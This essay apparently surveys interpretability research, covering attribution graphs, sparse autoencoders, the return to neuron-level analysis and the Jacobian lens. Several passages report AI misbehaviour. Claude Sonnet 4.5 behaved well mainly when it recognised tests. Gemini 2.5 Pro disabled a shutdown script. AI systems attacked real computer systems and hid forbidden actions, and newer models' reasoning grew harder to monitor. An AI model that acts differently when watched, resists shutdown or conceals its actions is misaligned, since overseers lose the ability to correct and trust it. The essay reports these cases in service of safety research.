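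The method also has a close predecessor. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to trace circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues call the core logic of their own graphs "essentially the same". Dunefsky was at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia, and the largest model they studied had 1.4 billion weights. One circuit they examined, in GPT-2 small, makes the model complete a span of years with an end date later than the start. Anthropic's researchers had also frozen attention patterns in their own earlier work. The formula for the arrows in the graphs, an activation multiplied by a derivative, has the same form as a standard way of scoring pixels in saliency maps.

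Attribution graphs differ from saliency maps, which score only the input, by also scoring the steps between input and output. Many earlier circuit studies worked with single neurons, which mix concepts, or with whole attention heads and MLPs, which do many jobs at once. Ameisen and colleagues extended the 2024 method to features that write to many layers, and combined it with pruning, an interactive viewer and tests on the original model. Whether the result counts as a new tool depends on the date of comparison, since it is an incremental change from the previous year's method but very different from the probes of 2016.

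### The release for open-weight models

Critics can add that attribution graphs don't need a frontier model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) appeared two months after the papers and announced a library that builds the graphs for popular open-weight models. The library, listed on PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, also lets users modify features and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graph viewer, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is another attempt from outside Anthropic.

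This objection is correct about the method. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated it on their 18-layer model, where one graph showed how the model completes an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Outsiders can repeat the method but, as with the Jacobian lens, can't check its results on Claude. Nobody could have known from an 18-layer model that graphs of a commercial model would be readable.

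Calling Haiku a frontier model is a little generous, though, since the same paper describes it as Anthropic's lightweight model. Amodei acknowledges in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's most capable models are "more complicated still". The Haiku study is therefore only a partial test of whether interpretability methods scale.

### From describing models to approving them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants interpretability to work like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding a finished model's tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers would train the model further to address any problems and then scan it again. He expects such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides to deploy its most capable models, so a mistaken result could put people at risk, which was not true of the older studies of grammar. His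 goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release are the clearest example of the new purpose. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between activations on prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations while the tests ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe this as a partial fix, so the true rate could well differ from 8%, and subtracting a vector may disturb more than the recognition of tests. Even so, the team learned before release that the 0% was unreliable.

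On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It said it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. It advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and to develop new ones only when these fail.

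The team's own example is a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was notified partway through that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers concluded from its written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took precedence, Gemini always complied.

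DeepMind's team gave up on understanding a model thoroughly enough to be sure that nothing in it is hidden, though it does not rule out that this ambitious programme would succeed with more time. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the most ambitious version was probably dead. One commenter on the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their discoveries would be for. The team says this kind of objection might be true, and that its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more sharply that if researchers must always beat simple methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that outperforms those methods will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding.

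Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

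He gives two reasons that would have made little sense in 2016. The first is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". The second is that models were getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

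Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but full decomposition is no longer its main aim. This is a drawback, particularly for release decisions, because a complete description of a model could in principle show that it has no hidden goal. An investigation that begins with an incident can explain that incident without showing what else the model might do.

### Whether the change concedes the critics' point

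Both changes look like a concession, since the simple tools that DeepMind recommends are mostly old ones. Lindsey's team corrected the Sonnet 4.5 tests with the same kind of subtraction that Turner's group used in 2023. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had invested in them for years. Nanda told his audience that the ambitious work had been useless for this problem and that a single pair of prompts had been enough.

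Many of the critics' objections to the field's methods have held up. DeepMind's team ran the kind of practical comparison Casper had asked for and found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. A long-standing sceptic of the field said the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and credited Nanda for announcing it when most people change course quietly.

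The critics' case is much weaker on what the methods are used for. Word arithmetic is old, but nobody in 2013 could have used it to discover that a safety test had stopped working, because no model then could tell that it was being tested. The preference for simple tools also strengthens the scaling argument, because the interesting part of the Sonnet 4.5 result was the model rather than the technique.

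The Gemini study fits less well with the view that safety work depends on a model's internals, because the researchers solved the problem by reading text and rewriting a prompt. This worked only because Gemini's written reasoning showed the source of its confusion. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey reports, this approach will work in fewer cases, and researchers will need the activations, even for a method as simple as subtraction.

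## Sparse autoencoders compared with earlier sparse coding

A researcher who has a model's activations still needs to break them into units that can be interpreted. For years, individual neurons looked like a poor choice because so many of them respond to unrelated things. The best-known alternative is the sparse autoencoder, which is a good test of both views. Its mathematics comes from vision research in the 1990s, but only Anthropic could have applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, and only OpenAI could have applied it to GPT-4.

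### Why one neuron responds to several things

In InceptionV1, an image classifier that many early interpretability researchers studied, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can't tell what one is responding to just from the fact that it is active.

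In 2022 an Anthropic team studied an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the activation identifies it, so (0, 3) must be the second concept and (3, 4) the third. The second neuron is active in both cases, which makes it polysemantic. This method fails when the first two concepts occur together, because their sum can be identical to an activation for the third. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as most topics are from most text.

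Neurons can also be polysemantic because the concepts don't line up with them, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out. For example, a network with two neurons might store two concepts at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but each neuron helps represent both. Rotating the axes would separate them without adding any directions.

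Bricken's team found another cause of neurons with several meanings when it tried to train language models without superposition. Some neurons still had several meanings even when only one neuron could be active at a time. The team explained this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that situation but only ⅓ in the others, so its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the correct token gets a probability of ½ in every situation, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The team concluded that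 changing the architecture could not produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning, and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models.

### How the method separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i in this activation, which is never negative. The collection of directions is known as a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than h has entries. An encoder computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimise

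‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose b is zero and the dictionary holds the three directions from the earlier example. The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with strengths that add up to 2.8. It also equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses only the third direction, with a strength of 2. Both descriptions have zero error, so the second is preferred because its penalty is smaller.

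The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. If the third feature has strength f, the error is (2 − f)² and the penalty is λf, so the total is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder would give a strength of 1.8 when the true value is 2. More seriously, the description with the lower penalty may not be the correct one. If the text contained the first two concepts together, the autoencoder would still pick the third. The method works to the extent that models represent few concepts at a time, and nobody can tell from the reconstruction error whether they do.

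Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally hard (NP-hard), but dictionary learning, the field that studies this problem, has many algorithms for approximating the solution. Bricken's team tried several before choosing the autoencoder, which it calls a weak one, partly because autoencoders scale easily to billions of examples. The team also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information the language model itself can't use. An autoencoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers and should be about as powerful.

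### From photographs to word vectors

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the precursor to this calculation in *Nature* in 1996. They wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and searched for about two hundred patterns that could rebuild each patch, using only a few at a time. Like the autoencoder, their method minimized squared error plus a penalty on the patterns' strengths, but it found the strengths for each patch by repeated adjustment instead of with a trained encoder. The resulting patterns were short edges at various angles, which Olshausen and Field evaluated against recordings from real cells. Both the idea and the finding were new in this line of work.

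*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, applied sparse coding to word vectors like those Mikolov's team had produced two years earlier. They converted vectors from four existing methods into longer vectors made up mostly of zeros, using the same penalty on absolute values. In a second version, every entry was either zero or one. As part of the evaluation, human judges saw several words that scored highly on one entry and one word that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. People can do this reliably only if the entry means something. Both the object of study and the aim of making a machine's representations readable were new, but the idea and most of the method came from earlier work on sparse coding.

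In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to explain how a single vector represents a word with several meanings. They found that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the piece of clothing, the drawn match and the act of fastening. Sparse coding could recover these senses using a shared dictionary of about 2,000 directions. The finding was new, and it is close to the superposition hypothesis that Anthropic's researchers later applied to neurons. Researchers at Goodfire cite the 2018 work in their account of the hypothesis's origins.

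SPINE, which Anant Subramanian and colleagues published the same year, used an autoencoder with sparsity constraints to turn word vectors into longer, sparser ones. Human judges again looked for the intruder, and found the new vectors much more interpretable than the originals. Researchers were therefore using sparse autoencoders on language five years before Anthropic's paper, though only on fixed tables of word vectors.

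*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, extended sparse coding from tables of word vectors to the vectors inside a transformer, which change with a word's context and from layer to layer. The team collected these vectors from all the layers of BERT, a Google language model, and learned a single dictionary of directions for them using non-negative sparse coding, an iterative algorithm. To interpret a direction, they read the passages in which it was strongest and used LIME, a standard technique, to estimate which words were responsible. The paper used an old algorithm to show for the first time that a transformer's internal vectors could be decomposed in this way.

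The 2021 paper has documented links to earlier sparse coding, which are better evidence of borrowing than resemblance alone. Olshausen, whose work on photographs came a quarter of a century earlier, is a co-author. The paper cites Arora's work on word senses as the reason to expect the method to succeed. Its subtitle also used the phrase "linear superposition" a year before Anthropic published its paper on superposition.

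### The 2023 papers

Two groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023 and published within weeks of each other. The first paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, studied small models from the open-weight Pythia family. The team evaluated the features with an automated test from OpenAI, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses that description to predict where the feature will be active. The features scored better than directions from several alternative methods. The project was small compared with later work, and used computing donated by CoreWeave and free credits from OpenAI for the automated test.

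Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper in October. They studied a one-layer model whose MLP had 512 neurons. They recorded activations for 8 billion data points and trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, then concentrated on one with 4,096. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, lists examples including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, most of which nobody could have spotted by looking at single neurons. Human evaluators who didn't know whether they were looking at features or neurons rated the features as significantly more interpretable.

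"Towards Monosemanticity" says of its formula that "This decomposition is not new", and calls it a factorisation of the kind commonly used in dictionary learning. It also credits Cunningham's group with investigating the approach independently. Some of its practical advice on training was new, such as restarting features that had stopped responding to anything, and it examined what the features do inside the model in more detail than earlier work had. It takes no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

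They also spent a long time looking for a single metric that showed whether an autoencoder was working, and found none that was satisfactory. DeepMind's team had the same problem in 2024.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. Cunningham had joined Anthropic by then and was a coauthor. The team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

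In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 2.7 million active features in the middle dictionary and 12 million in the largest. Making the dictionary eight times bigger therefore produced a little over four times as many active features.

The features were more abstract than any in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to transit infrastructure, including tunnels, ferries and wormholes. For four features with straightforward meanings, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each fitted the proposed description. The strong activations all fitted, while the weaker ones fitted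 less well.

This test shows that the concept is present when the feature is strongly active. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature becomes active when the concept is present, which can matter more for safety work. A feature that responds only to deception would still be a poor way to detect it if it missed half the cases. The researchers found features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

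In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They replaced the penalty with a rule from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, which keeps the k strongest features and sets all others to zero. In the worked example, multiplying the activation (1.2, 1.6) by each direction gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, only the third feature is kept, at its full strength of 2, so the penalty no longer distorts it. They also made changes that left few dead features even in their largest dictionary, whereas most of the 34 million features in the dictionary Templeton's team trained were dead.

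Both papers were new in scale. Gao's team also improved the method, though its central rule was eleven years old. Both teams found that the autoencoder's error falls in a regular way as the dictionary and the computing budget grow, which nobody could have learned from a small experiment. Templeton's team used this regularity to decide how long to train its largest dictionary. This is good evidence that scaling is a real experiment, but weaker evidence that the result was worth having, because the team measured progress by the same loss that it trained on. The team called this loss a useful proxy but admitted that it lacked a gold standard for judging a dictionary.

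### Comparisons with simple methods

In 2025, results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team damaged the method's reputation. The team had expected autoencoder features to help classifiers handle unfamiliar data, and tested this on requests that showed harmful intent. An ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts such as jailbreaks, which users write to get around a model's safeguards. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made the technique a lower priority.

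A likely reason is that the autoencoder discards information. The ordinary probe has access to the full activation, including whatever the reconstruction misses, which could be as much as 35% of the variance in Templeton's autoencoders. The training objective does not ensure that the autoencoder keeps the information a particular safety task will need.

AxBench, a benchmark from a Stanford group led by Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, compared many more methods on two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of a large set of concepts, it tested how well each method could detect the concept in text and, separately, how well it could make the model write about it. One of the simplest methods was best at detection. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the difference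 as a probe. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that changed its activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that these tests favor other methods. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests already knows what to look for and can collect labelled examples, so a method that uses those labels should do better. An autoencoder needs no labels, and its supporters mainly wanted it for open-ended searches, where DeepMind's team agrees that it does better. But the original hope was broader, and the features also looked less specific on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten reports that the feature for "God" in the 512-neuron network responded to all kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

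Work on the technique has continued. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for instance, proposes autoencoders that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. But several researchers had begun to question whether the field had been right to give up on neurons.

### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made the first strong case for describing circuits with neurons instead of autoencoder features. Two of AxBench's creators wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, and they presented it at ICML that summer. The usual argument for autoencoders was that describing a computation in neurons would take far too many of them. The team traced circuits for several tasks by using gradients to score each neuron's contribution, and found that neurons gave descriptions about as sparse as autoencoder features did. Neuron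 circuits also avoid reconstruction errors because they don't need a stand-in network.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited the neuron for cats and cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He attributes much of InceptionV1's apparent muddle to its design and the weak tools of the time. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% are in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with newer architectural features.

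This contradicts Bricken's team less directly than it seems to, because they doubted that architecture could make every neuron in a *language* model unambiguous, and Cammarata's cleanest result is for images. His evidence on language models is rougher. In 2023 he and others at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. Chance alone would move that estimate by only a few percentage points. But GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the improvement must come from better tools and a different standard for success, and nobody has worked out how much comes from each. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about people who compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's figure of 90% for a newer model.

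On 10 November, his colleagues published firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Neurons in this kind of model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and most of their influence came from these two extremes. The team then sorted each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered much more than the others.

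They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. That is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom comes close to the concept, so even a vague description would often pass. A harder test asked the model to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the real neuron with the simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong description. All of these results come from the company itself, whose business is interpretability, and it says that some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic.

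Thirteen days later, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by studying neurons' outputs (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the Jacobian lens, explained in the next section, can turn that vector into words. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

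In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The usual automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

Most researchers in 2023 would have called this neuron polysemantic, since passwords and Gospels have nothing to do with each other. Shone and Dunlap can say that it has one meaning, because it always adds "John". Cammarata's example of pointed shapes similarly relies on a broader description that covers both cases. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda objects to this approach. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the definition, so it is worth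 watching tests that don't depend on it, such as predicting a neuron's activity or putting the neuron to use.

Shone and Dunlap tried the second of these in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons in open-weight models by their descriptions, without labelled examples. These neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training. Autoencoders had been one of the few promising tools for that task.

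*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence. In the image classifier AlexNet, it found that neurons gave a less complete account of the network than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and were harder for people to understand. Because AlexNet dates from 2012, Cammarata could argue that it has the same faults as InceptionV1, but nobody has shown that it does. Nanda has a different worry, which applies even if single neurons are easy to interpret. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks, and a list of what each neuron does alone would not reveal that plan.

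### What the scaling effort was worth

Only the developers of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 could have shown that these models contain millions of readable features. Critics who knew the history of sparse coding could not have been sure of this beforehand. Sparse autoencoders also led to the transcoders used in attribution graphs, which are closely related and reuse much of the engineering.

Testing whether features were useful for detecting concepts or steering models did not require a frontier model. AxBench did it with open-weight models small enough for a university to run. Someone could have run the same comparison on a small model in late 2023, when autoencoders first worked on Pythia, and Casper was asking for something like it by May 2024. Instead, the field ran the more expensive experiment on frontier models first. If the comparison had come first, the laboratories might still have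 scaled autoencoders up, but probably as a tool for exploration and with a smaller share of their researchers. However, a poor result on Gemma would not have proved that the method was useless on a larger model, and Anthropic could reasonably have wanted to test that itself.

The return to neurons makes the case for sparse autoencoders a little weaker still. Researchers thought autoencoders were necessary because they could not interpret individual neurons. If better tools make most of a 2026 model's neurons readable, autoencoders solved a smaller problem than it seemed in a network of 512 neurons. But the evidence comes from Qwen, Llama and other models that anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and regrets that nobody can tell whether it applies to the laboratories' own models, whose architectures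 are not public, but expects that at least some of it would. Anthropic could find out by running the same tests on Claude.

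## The Jacobian lens compared with earlier ways of reading hidden layers

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to describe a neuron's output in words, is a good test of both views. Anthropic's team compared it with earlier methods, published the code, and sent a draft to an outside group that tried the method on an open-weight model. The people who disagreed about it in July 2026 therefore had much the same evidence.

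### How the lens turns a vector into words

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies W_U, the fixed matrix that scores every token after the last layer, to the middle layers. This works reasonably well near the end of the model, but earlier layers may store the same concept along a different direction, in which case the readout is gibberish.

The Jacobian lens translates the vector before applying W_U. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of a very small change in one input number. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer l and position t. The output is the residual stream at the end of the model, at position t or any later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged them into one matrix per layer:

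J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over passages, t and t′ ≥ t

To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm is the model's standard rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The readout is the words with the highest scores. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

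In a toy model with a two-word vocabulary, "tea" and "milk", each hidden vector has two numbers. W_U is the identity, so the first number is the score for "tea" and the second is the score for "milk", and this example omits the rescaling. If a middle layer holds h = (0, 1) and the later layers swap the two numbers, the final vector is (1, 0) and the model outputs "tea". The logit lens applies W_U directly to h and gives "milk". The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by the Jacobian of the later layers, which for a swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The result is (1, 0), so the Jacobian lens gives "tea".

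The team averages over prompts because real layers treat different prompts differently. If the later layers made the swap on three prompts in four and left h unchanged on the fourth, J would have rows (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), and the lens would turn h into (0.75, 0.25). It would rank "tea" first on every prompt, including those where the model is about to say "milk". The team wants this behaviour because it is looking for what a vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later, regardless of how the model uses it on a particular prompt.

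Anyone can try both lenses on a small public model. *J-Space* ran them on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is only one prompt, but it shows the kind of gain averaging brings.

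### What the paper owes to earlier lenses

The tuned lens, from 2023, also corrects each layer before applying W_U, using a linear map and a constant trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training makes it a poor tool for studying unspoken steps. On one of their prompts, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only word fragments in the first 58% of the model, but later showed "Mars" and "red" too. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through and mostly missed "Mars". In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the learned constant, which is the same for every input.

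Neel Nanda explains the difference in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentaries invited by Anthropic. A map fitted to the final output predicts what the model will probably represent at the end from what it represents now. If "spider" usually leads to "eight", the fitted map can learn to go straight from one to the other. The Jacobian measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further computation, so it more closely reflects what the vector contains at that layer.

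Averaging Jacobians also has a precedent. In 2023 Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to get a linear map, and showed that it could approximate how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Their map for "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". The Jacobian lens instead averages Jacobians from a hidden layer to the whole output vocabulary, using general text rather than examples of one relation.

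Future Lens, also from 2023, looks for words that the model will produce at later positions. Patchscopes, from 2024, copies an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it. The result can be a phrase or a sentence, whereas the logit lens and the Jacobian lens give single tokens. Gurnee's team concedes that methods producing free text can express relationships its own lens can't, but says that they take more compute and carry a greater risk of descriptions with no basis in the activations.

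The paper credits the logit lens for the premise of the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens for the correction for each layer, and Hernandez's group for the averaged Jacobian. It gives less credit to Future Lens, which it lists among methods that extend the lens idea in directions "orthogonal to ours".

The team's own tests of variants cast doubt on that description. One variant measures a vector's effect on the output at its own position but not at later ones. Nanda points out that such variants only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that the rest of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from counting future tokens. His example is the name "Michael Jordan". By the time a model has processed "Jordan", it has probably retrieved the fact that he played basketball. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up later, so a lens restricted to the next word tends to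 miss it. The purpose of Future Lens was to look beyond the next word.

The overlap is only partial because the Jacobian lens finds its directions by measuring causal effects and is not trained to predict later words. Gurnee's team reports that the single-position variant looks better than the logit lens in the earlier layers. Nanda notes that the tests would not show this difference well. They count a concept as found if it appears at any layer, and most concepts are still present in the later layers, where the logit lens works.

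### How much better the readouts are

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the team checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for foreign-language prompts, multi-step arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The team tested only concepts with single-token names, which suits every lens in the comparison but leaves out many concepts a model might use.

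They also tested whether the directions affected the model's output. On the two-step questions, removing a concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output roughly twice as much as removing the direction either of the other lenses gave for that concept. But at predicting the model's next word, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the model.

The Jacobian lens also needs little data. It beat the other two methods with an average over as few as 10 passages, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs no training. A commenter under *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* called it a "straightforward upgrade to the logit lens" and planned to make a set of them for the models their team uses most.

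Gurnee's team says twice that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, and calls it very useful in practice. A critic can fairly conclude that someone could have found a good part of what the paper reports using the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It is harder to argue that the result was already known, because someone would have had to run the experiments.

### Swapping one concept for another

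The experiments change a concept inside the model and track the effects. Suppose the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an activation is (3, 0.5, 2). Swapping the two concepts gives (0.5, 3, 2). The third number, which represents everything else in the activation, stays the same. Real lens directions are rarely at right angles, so the team uses the pseudoinverse, a standard tool from linear algebra, to calculate how much of each concept is present.

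Replacing spider with ant, which changed Claude's answer from 8 legs to 6, was one of a larger set of swaps. Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with a random alternative of the same kind made the model's top answer match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The team also tested whether swapping the direction for "spider" changes a middle step or changes the answer directly, which could happen if that direction contains a little of "8". They swapped either the middle step or the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If that swap had worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

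Another experiment tested whether one representation serves several purposes. The team made the same swap, replacing Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China", on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps made the expected answer Claude's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the count to 101.

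A random disturbance would seldom put exactly the right answer on top, so a 40% success rate is good evidence that different parts of the model read the same representation. But the intervention failed in most trials, so the France example alone makes it look more reliable than it is. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

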